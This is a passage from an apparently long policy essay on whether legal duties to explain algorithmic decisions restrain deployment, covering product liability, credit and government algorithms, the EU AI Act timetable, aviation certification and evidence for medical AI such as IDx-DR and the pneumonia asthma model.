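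It is therefore useful to ask whether an explanation rule is harder to satisfy for an organisation that abuses its power than for one that doesn't. This applies the pass-rate test for gates and rubber stamps to the use of power. If both organisations can satisfy the rule equally well, it can make power look legitimate without giving anyone reason to believe it is. Lazar makes the related point that a mere feeling of understanding is not enough.

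The argument establishes what the powerful owe, but a legal duty to explain may not make them supply it. The argument also fits some systems better than others. Lazar accepts that patients may reasonably prefer an unexplained treatment that works better, because researchers can test treatments in trials and doctors usually want what their patients want. Neither condition holds for a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

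### From reviewing a decision to answering for it

Explanation can also affect who takes the blame when a system fails. Because an explanation lets a person review the system's output, others hold that person responsible for accepting it. The developer can then expect to pay less for failures, which makes the system cheaper to release.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital program makes 10 harmful errors a year. Damages average $1 million, and 30% of injured patients win their claims.

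| | Developer pays 80% of damages | Developer pays 30% of damages |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability per year | $2.4 million | $0.9 million |
| Saving if more testing prevents half the errors | $1.2 million | $0.45 million |
| Cost of that testing | $1 million | $1 million |

A developer that pays 80% of the damages saves money by testing more before release. If the doctor's review cuts that share to 30%, the developer saves money by releasing the program as it is, even though the patients face the same errors.

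Green's study, the best source on how policies assign people to review algorithms, covers 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can escape the restriction by adding a person. Fourteen emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input, which generally includes reviewers understanding the system. Several of those seven recommend explanations for that purpose. An explanation can therefore help a token reviewer officially count as a meaningful one.

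Green argues that reviewers mostly can't do the job. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. But an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. Green's study gives good reason to think that officials often assign people a check they can't perform, though it doesn't measure blame directly.

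Responsibility can then be misplaced onto the human operator, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone, as summarised by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator. Elish developed the idea from several well-known accidents and their press coverage. Because the cases were chosen, they can show that people misplace responsibility, but not how often.

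Green describes such blame-shifting in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, even though its leaders had chosen to use the software and the chief had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time. According to Green, Austria's employment service similarly praises its algorithm as objective and precise, but calls it a mere "second opinion" when people complain.

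### Who has paid so far

Public blame and legal liability don't always fall on the same people. In Detroit, the investigators took much of the blame, but the city paid the wrongly arrested man $300,000 in a 2024 settlement. *Loomis* and the Indiana Supreme Court's similar 2010 ruling in *Malenchik* concerned whether judges could use a score, and neither decided who pays for a mistake.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although federal investigators criticised its safety culture. This looks much like a moral crumple zone, even though the driver was at fault.

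A Florida jury reached a more mixed verdict in August 2025 over a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman. Although the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla, it ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal also rejected Air Canada's attempt to avoid paying for its chatbot's bad advice. The airline had pointed out that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have checked one page against another.

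None of these cases depended on whether someone had received an explanation of a model's output. The closest legal mechanism for shifting blame through explanation is an older American doctrine on prescription drugs and devices. In most states, a manufacturer satisfies its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. If courts extended this doctrine to decision-support software, the disclosures that help a program qualify for the FDA's exemption could also reduce its developer's liability. But the doctrine covers only failures to warn, so a patient could still argue that the software's design was defective. The disclosures could also hurt the developer in court by proving that it knew about a weakness and released the product anyway.

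The claim that explanation makes release cheaper is plausible but unproven. Vendor contracts and insurance premiums would be good places to look for evidence. If insurers charge developers that supply explanations less than those that don't, for products with the same error rate, that would be direct evidence.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

A new European law, Directive 2024/2853, makes it much harder to shift the cost of injuries onto a reviewer. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). It also counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

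Suppose a patient in Berlin is injured after a doctor follows a program's advice on a dose. If the patient's claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form that people can understand. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the developer may have to compile and organise material as well as hand over existing documents. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

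Disclosure may not be enough if the model is too complex to follow. Article 10(4) helps claimants who face "excessive difficulties" in proving their case because of technical or scientific complexity. If they can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it. They don't have to explain which features of the AI system make their case so hard to prove. These presumptions are rebuttable, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes. The developer can still try to show that the program was sound or that something else caused the injury, but this will be harder if it can't explain its own model.

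The Directive also limits how far a manufacturer can benefit from the doctor's mistake. If a defect and a third party's act both contributed to the injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient the full amount, though it may try to recover some of it from the hospital. In the invented example, a developer that pays all the damages has an expected liability of $3 million a year. Testing that prevents half the errors then costs $1 million and saves $1.5 million, so it pays for itself again.

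Under the duty to disclose, unlike most of the explanation requirements that critics attack, the developer faces an opponent with a reason to challenge the evidence and a judge who can draw a damaging conclusion if the developer withholds it. The duty applies only after an injury, so it can't stop a release directly, but it gives developers a reason to keep good test records and avoid models they couldn't defend.

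Explanations may still help a developer avoid liability under the Directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts consider its labelling and instructions when deciding this. A developer could argue that its program was safe because it displayed its reasons and told doctors to check them. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give that argument when few doctors could have found the error.

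The Directive also leaves out many of the harms that explanation rules address. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The loan applicant rejected because of her postcode couldn't claim under it, and neither could families wrongly accused of benefit fraud. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

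Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law, which applies from 9 December.

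The national versions may differ on the rules that increase manufacturers' liability for opaque products. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to trigger the presumptions. States can also choose whether to let manufacturers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale. Germany keeps that defence for most products, while Finland excludes it. This defence could matter a great deal for models that fail in ways even their developers didn't expect.

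If a state misses the deadline, an injured patient there may have to rely mainly on the old national rules, because a directive doesn't generally bind private companies until the state implements it. The new rules also apply only to products put on sale or into service after 8 December 2026. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects their practical effect to become clear only with the first court rulings on when a software fault justifies compensation.

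## Rules under which a missing explanation blocks use

Under product liability law, developers are liable only after someone is hurt. A few rules apply earlier and make it unlawful to use a system if its operator can't explain its decisions. These rules are the best evidence that explanation requirements can restrain deployment, although in several cases the explanation requirement contributed less to the restraint than people tend to assume.

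### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender may instead tell the applicant that she can ask for the reasons. The reasons must be specific and must be the ones the lender actually used. An applicant who gets a notice that doesn't meet these requirements can sue for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000.

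The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when none of the listed reasons is accurate. For example, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough.

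The duty has influenced the models that lenders build. A traditional scorecard adds points for each factor, so a lender can read the reasons for a score from the points. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax announced a neural network constrained so that, for instance, more missed payments could never improve a score. The network could also produce reasons for each refusal. Bank supervisors' 2011 guidance on validating models pushed lenders in the same direction. It is hard to say how many other models lenders abandoned, because they seldom publish the ones they reject.

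But explanation tools also gave lenders a lawful way to use models they might otherwise have avoided. In 2020 the CFPB acknowledged that uncertainty about refusal notices might be slowing the adoption of AI, and it reassured lenders that the rules were flexible. Under the official commentary, a lender need not tell an applicant how or why a factor counted against her. The lender may pick the main reasons by comparing her with people who barely passed or with all applicants. In 2022 the research group FinRegLab and academics at Stanford tested several explanation tools on lending models. Some reliably identified the features behind refusals, even for complex models, but the tools varied in quality. The duty therefore blocks a complex model only when no good enough tool is available to explain it.

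The explicit bar on unexplainable models lasted just under three years. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular among the documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that even lawful guidance should return only if it was needed to reduce compliance burdens. The 2023 circular appears to be still in place, since the National Consumer Law Center's library marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn but not the 2023 one. The statute and its main regulation still require specific reasons, so a lender that can't produce them still breaks the law when it refuses someone.

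### Government algorithms in France, the Netherlands and Houston

In 2018 France allowed public authorities to make more individual decisions entirely by algorithm. In exchange, they had to control the algorithm well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how they had applied it to her. The MP Paula Forteza had added that wording in *Amendement n° CL237* (2018). Senators challenged the law, and the Constitutional Council upheld it in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). The Council inferred from the duty to explain that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. It also noted that authorities may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings they have to keep secret.

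This ruling has stood for more than eight years, and it bars a class of systems before anyone uses them. But a neural network that finished learning before deployment doesn't revise its rules in use, so an authority that had validated it could argue that this part of the ruling doesn't apply. The authority would still have to be able to explain its decisions.

The ruling also covers only decisions that rest entirely on an algorithm, so an authority can avoid it by involving an official. The Conseil constitutionnel (2020) accepted that universities, whose staff could use algorithms to help sort applicants, need not disclose their method to everyone beforehand. They had to publish their criteria afterwards and state how far they had used algorithms. The Défenseur des droits (2025), France's official defender of citizens' rights, reports persistent questions about what human involvement consists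 of in "partially automated" decisions and about the explanations people receive.

A Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system already in use that combined data on taxes, benefits, housing and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud. SyRI had had a legal basis since 2014, and authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods of several cities. The government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. Neither the court nor the people SyRI flagged could verify how it worked, and many of those people didn't know they had been flagged. The government did not appeal or bring SyRI back. In 2024, however, the Dutch Senate approved a new law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by critics, on sharing data between authorities.

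Secrecy was an important ground for the SyRI judgment, but the judges also objected to the amount of data involved and to weak safeguards. The government might therefore still have lost if it had published its model.

Houston's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to judge how much teachers improved their pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers based partly on those scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret. Teachers and their union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. The district couldn't easily fix a mistake, since correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The judge rejected the union's broader argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all.

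The district settled that October, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of such scores for as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The practical effect was smaller than the case's reputation suggests, because the school board had already failed to renew the SAS contract in 2016. The lawsuit did, however, create a barrier to bringing the practice back.

Neither court measured how often the system was right. Both systems could have failed for the same reasons even if SyRI had identified fraud very accurately and the Houston scores had been nearly perfect. These cases show that a missing explanation can help stop a system, but not that the systems stopped this way are worse than the ones allowed. A separate argument for stopping them is that a teacher should be able to correct an error in her own score, even if errors are rare.

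### European rights before use and after a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under Article 15, people subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 can therefore make a system unlawful before anyone uses it, whereas a person normally invokes Article 15 after a refusal.

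In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, so it didn't explain the refusal.

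An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done its duty without supplying anything further. The woman sued again. A court-appointed expert thought she needed the data used, the formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

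On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", and that companies must provide one even when the system is complex. Handing over a formula is not enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, though the company would still have some choice about which changes to mention. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. According to the Court's summary, national law may not impose a blanket ban on access when a trade secret is at stake.

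This standard is demanding and has an outside judge, but the woman had waited more than five years since winning in 2019, and the ruling did not stop Dun & Bradstreet from scoring anyone. Austria's highest administrative court has since limited who can use the right. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned a decision in favour of a man who had first asked about his data in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his credit score, but the lower court hadn't established that a specific automated decision about him followed, and the possibility of one wasn't enough.

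German regulators have fined companies for poor explanations. Enforcement Tracker records a €300,000 fine in 2023 against Deutsche Kreditbank, which had automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit history and a high income. In its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had failed to explain similar refusals adequately. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process. A fine makes poor explanations more expensive, but a bank can pay it and continue to use the model.

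Regulators can also order a company to stop, though in one Austrian case the reason was a missing legal basis rather than a missing explanation. Datenschutz-Notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an energy supplier that accepted an online application and then rejected it about a minute later because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. In September 2025 the regulator barred the agency from calculating scores about that applicant for automated decisions without the applicant's consent, because none of the exceptions in Article 22 covered the agency. The supplier did qualify for the contract exception, so the regulator only reprimanded it for explaining too little.

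Lawmakers can also relax the prohibition but keep the explanation requirement. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act lifts the default ban on automated decisions, except those using specially protected data such as health records, but retains the right to an explanation, so decisions that were previously unlawful become lawful with an explanation attached. The European Commission also proposed weakening Article 22, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between the member states dropped the proposal. The member states were still considering the wider GDPR reform in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

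### The AI Act's uneven timetable

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act both apply before a high-risk system goes on sale. Article 13 requires transparency, and Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The right to an explanation in Article 86 arises only after a decision.

The 2026 amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86.

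| Duty | When the person or company owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22: no solely automated decision without an exception | Before the decision | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR Article 15: information about the logic | On request, usually after the decision | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act Articles 13 and 14: transparency and human oversight | Before sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
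| AI Act Article 86: explanation of a decision | After the decision | 2 August 2026 |

The last date follows from Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable. Under that timetable, an employer may already owe a rejected applicant an explanation even though the developer of its recruitment software doesn't yet have to make the software interpretable. The employer might argue that Article 86 doesn't cover any system until December 2027, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply yet either, and courts will have to decide whether that is right.

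The amended Article 111 also gives a firm that expects trouble with the transparency rules a reason to deploy sooner. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start, those rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment system sold in November 2027 and left unchanged would stay outside the Act's high-risk duties, but the same system launched in January 2028 would have to comply. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

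Article 86 also has a weaker sanction than the design duties. A provider that breaches its obligations can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the list of duties that carry this fine, and Article 86 isn't on it. Member states can set their own penalties for breaches of Article 86, so the penalty for ignoring a request may vary by country. Individuals can complain to an authority, which has wider powers over the system.

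### Aircraft and learned components

European aviation has been much stricter about machine learning, though mostly for reasons other than explanation. A new airliner needs a certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before it carries passengers. Its maker must show that a failure that could destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, meaning about one in a billion flight hours. As with the EU's benchmark for self-driving cars, testing alone can't demonstrate a rate that low, so certification relies heavily on how engineers develop the software. They write down each requirement and trace it to the code and the tests that verify it.

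A neural network breaks this chain because it learns from images what a runway looks like. An engineer can write a requirement that the software must recognise a runway, but can't point to the lines of code that define one. EASA worked on the problem with the Swiss company Daedalean in 2020 and 2021, and then published guidance on what it calls learning assurance. Developers have to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data represent them, and measure how well the network performs on data it hasn't seen.

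EASA treats explainability as a separate requirement. Engineers and accident investigators need enough information to analyse the system's behaviour, while pilots need information they can use when making a decision. But EASA accepts that it may not be possible to explain completely how the system works. Developers can partly compensate with other measures, such as software that monitors the network in flight and switches to a conventional backup. An incomplete explanation therefore doesn't automatically keep a component off the aircraft.

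Learned components have stayed out of critical functions because they are difficult to assure. In its 2024 guidance, EASA anticipated limits on machine learning at the two highest assurance levels, which cover components whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The limits would last until the industry had more experience, with no fixed end date. EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed AI specifications in November 2025. The agency doesn't object to automation in general, since autopilots built on conventional software have landed airliners in fog for decades. Even with a perfect explanation of every output, a network would be unacceptable if its maker couldn't show that it fails rarely enough.

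The AI Act's explanation duties will apply to aviation indirectly. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to consider the Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, when it writes rules on AI safety components under seven articles of the aviation safety law. Holistic AI's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* notes that aviation keeps its existing authorities and approval procedures. Any new duty to explain will therefore add to existing certification requirements.

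### What the effective rules share

Four features recur in these cases, though few cases have all four: a judge outside the organisation, a standard that the explanation can fail, an affected person who can sue, and a default against using the system.

| Case | Outside judge | Standard | Who can sue | If the explanation is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit | Courts and regulators | Specific, accurate reasons | The applicant | The refusal is unlawful |
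| French automated decisions | Courts | A detailed, intelligible account | The person concerned | No fully automated decision |
| SyRI | A court | Verifiable, proportionate use of data | Rights groups and a union | Use continued until the judgment |
| Houston | A court | A fair chance to check the score | Teachers and their union | Use could continue until a court or settlement stopped it |
| Dun & Bradstreet | A regulator and courts | Procedure and principles actually applied | The customer | Scoring continued |
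| Aircraft | EASA | Assurance that rises with the danger | No lawsuit needed | EASA may accept other safeguards, but assurance must come before use |

FDA's exemption and H.R. 7390 mostly lack an outside judge, because they let the developer assess its own explanation first. A clear standard also matters, because a judge who can check only whether an explanation exists has little reason to reject it.

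Lawsuits matter most where no regulator reviews every system. Houston's teachers knew they had been scored, and their union could pay for lawyers. People flagged by SyRI often didn't know they had been flagged and depended on campaign groups to sue. EASA examines each aircraft design before approving it, so aircraft safety doesn't depend on passengers finding faults and suing.

The default, whether a system can stay in use during a dispute over its explanation, probably matters most because it determines which side delay hurts. Dun & Bradstreet faced an outside judge, a demanding standard and a determined claimant, yet it could keep scoring people during the years-long dispute. An aircraft maker in a similar dispute would have an uncertified aircraft, and so a strong reason to resolve the dispute quickly. California reversed the default for Cruise when it suspended the company's permits.

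Blocking use by default also delays good systems, along with bad ones, until the review ends. One way to limit this harm is to block only the disputed use. For example, if a lender couldn't adequately explain an automated refusal within 30 days, the law could require a person to reconsider the application without the model's score and bar further automated refusals by that model until the lender had fixed the problem. The lender could still approve people automatically.

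## Explanation compared with testing as evidence of safety

The courts that dealt with SyRI and the Houston teacher scores never measured how often either system was right. Medical regulators, by contrast, often have to judge a system that does well in tests but whose outputs nobody can explain. Whether they should accept it depends on which faults a test can miss and whether an explanation would reveal them.

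### The case for judging medical AI by results

Doctors use some treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Other treatments had plausible explanations but turned out to be harmful. Researchers had reasons to expect that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would help prevent lung cancer. In a large American trial, high-risk people who took them had higher rates of lung cancer and death than those who didn't, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

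In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current methods can explain AI advice about individual patients well enough to be useful. They want developers to validate systems thoroughly in many different populations and show that patients' health improves. Writing in *Science* the same year, Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how a model works. They also argue that if regulators approve only models that a simple explanation can approximate, developers may have to give up accuracy on scans and genetic data. They would prefer the FDA to ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices.

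Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions that involve fairness. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and software decides who gets one, they would accept a less accurate model that everyone can inspect. Patients are entitled to know the rule in that case, and a trial can't establish whether the rule is fair.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that validation is also insufficient when doctor and patient decide together. In one example, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Holm thinks the woman needs to know why this is better than the alternatives, and that the system's general accuracy doesn't answer her question. This is a good objection, but an explanation of the model may not answer her question either. It might list her age and tumour size as the main factors.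 She wants to know her chances of survival and the side effects under each option, and that information comes mostly from trials.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* responds to the critics by arguing that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate. That is possible, but it is a claim about results, so each product would need a trial to confirm it.

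### IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a doctor's review

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. No doctor reviews the photographs on the spot, so an explanation could not have served as the safety check. The FDA based its decision partly on a trial.

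*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care practices. The staff who operated the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took more extensive images of the same people's eyes, and specialists graded those images without seeing the AI's answers. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept IDx from accessing the software or the results until the data were final.

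Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with more than mild disease that it detects) was 87.2%, against a target of 85%. Its specificity (the share of everyone else that it clears) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The margin of error put sensitivity between 81.8% and 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target.

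The system also detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than it seems. A system that missed one such patient in six would still detect all 16 about 5% of the time.

An almost identical version of the system had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. At that rate, it would miss 30 of every 1,000 people with the disease, while the system in the trial would miss about 128. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap to a stricter comparison, less skilled photography and a less selected group of patients. Nobody could have learned this by studying how the network classifies images, because much of the gap came from the clinic and from how researchers measured the disease.

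IDx-DR has a partly explainable design. Separate detectors look for known signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their findings. Abràmoff and colleagues call this design "physiologically plausible". They argue that it makes the system less sensitive to small changes in an image and less likely to be racially biased, because the signs are the same in every ethnic group. The trial was a partial check on the claim about bias. It found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, but it included only 198 people with the disease, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

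The maker also accepts liability by contract, so it has less to gain from shifting blame to doctors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this arrangement as exceptional.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The IDx-DR trial measured accuracy but did not follow patients to see whether their health improved. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening came closer to doing that (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, *The Lancet*, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

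| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers, diagnosed in the two years after a clear screen | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers with no noticeable increase in false alarms, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Later screenings would probably have found many of the other extra cancers, and some might never have made the woman ill. Finding either type raises the share of cancers detected at screening, so that share alone doesn't measure how many women benefited.

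The 12% fall in the rate of interval cancers could also easily have been due to chance. The trial's main test was whether AI screening was more than 20% worse on this measure, and it showed that it was not. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

An explanation of how the network recognises a tumour would not settle any of these questions. The trial also tested the highlighted areas, together with the rest of the system. If they had led radiologists to recall many more healthy women, specificity would have fallen. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the highlighting and how much from sorting the scans.

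### How little evidence most devices publish

Few AI devices have evidence like this. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and the title gives its main finding. The public summaries often omit basic facts about smaller studies too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 of them:

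| Information | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| No study design | 46.7% |
| No sample size | 53.3% |
| No number of test sites | 81.6% |
| Demographics of the people studied | 4.5% |

Disclosure is not much better for newer devices. Fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had complete public figures for sensitivity and specificity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

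These studies cover only public evidence, and FDA may have seen more in confidential files. But a hospital choosing between products can't use those files. Some evidence also suggests that missing tests matter. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites research in which devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that testing would have prevented the recalls.

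Relying on testing instead of explanation would therefore require tests that most authorised devices have not had. A regulator that dropped an explanation requirement and relied on the usual evidence might gain very little.

### Asthma and the pneumonia model

A dangerous error can raise a model's score even on a large, honest test. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the team also trained a model that produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

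Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a true pattern in the records. A test on the same records would reward it for the following reasons:

1. Doctors knew that patients with asthma were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care.
2. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The model received each patient's history and test results, but not the treatment.
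3. The model learned from 9,847 patients that asthma goes with survival.
4. The researchers tested models on 4,352 other patients from the same dataset. Doctors had treated asthma in the same way there, so the low-risk predictions were again correct.
5. If a hospital then used the predictions to send patients home, those with asthma would lose the treatment that had made the predictions correct.

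Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. Model A predicts a 5% risk for each of them and Model B predicts 25%. A common way to score predictions is the average squared error, where r is the actual death rate and p is the predicted risk:

error = r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²

All the patients in the test data received intensive care, so r is 0.05. Model A's error is 0.0475 and Model B's is 0.0875, which makes Model A look much better. But if the hospital relies on Model A and sends 1,000 asthma patients home, 250 will die instead of 50.

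A bigger test set from the same hospitals would only make Model A's advantage more certain. Running the model in a working hospital without showing doctors its predictions wouldn't help either, because doctors would still send asthma patients to intensive care. A trial in which the model decided who went home could reveal the error, but only by putting patients at risk.

The team decided not to use the neural networks. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method that had also learned the asthma pattern but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

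Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate interpretable model on the same data. It adds up separate risk scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and a doctor can view each score as a graph. It performed slightly better than logistic regression and two opaque methods, random forests and boosted trees. It also showed two patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk, probably for the same reason as asthma.

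A defender of testing could say that the researchers had tested for the wrong thing. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) makes the related point that the asthma prediction is correct for an insurer estimating how many patients will die under normal care. It becomes an error only when a hospital uses it to decide who needs that care. A precise statement of the model's purpose might have exposed the mismatch, but the team knew the purpose from the start and saw the problem because they could read the rule.

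The rule was also unusually easy to question, because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous. If the model had underestimated the risk for patients with slightly low sodium, the graph might have looked reasonable and nobody would have investigated.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Image models can make similar errors by using irrelevant cues. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recounts how John Zech and colleagues found that their network for reading chest X-rays was relying on the word "portable" printed on some images. Hospitals tend to use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease without revealing anything about the lungs. This shortcut would raise the network's score in a test at the same hospital, but the network could perform much worse at a hospital that labels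 its X-rays differently.

Rudin is a leading critic of post-hoc explanations, largely because they can't match the original model everywhere, but accepts that one would have exposed this cue. For important decisions, though, Rudin wants models that people can read directly. One example compares COMPAS, the secret score in the *Loomis* case, with a model that predicts arrest within two years if a person meets any of three conditions:

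- is male and aged 18 to 20;
- is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- has more than three earlier offences.

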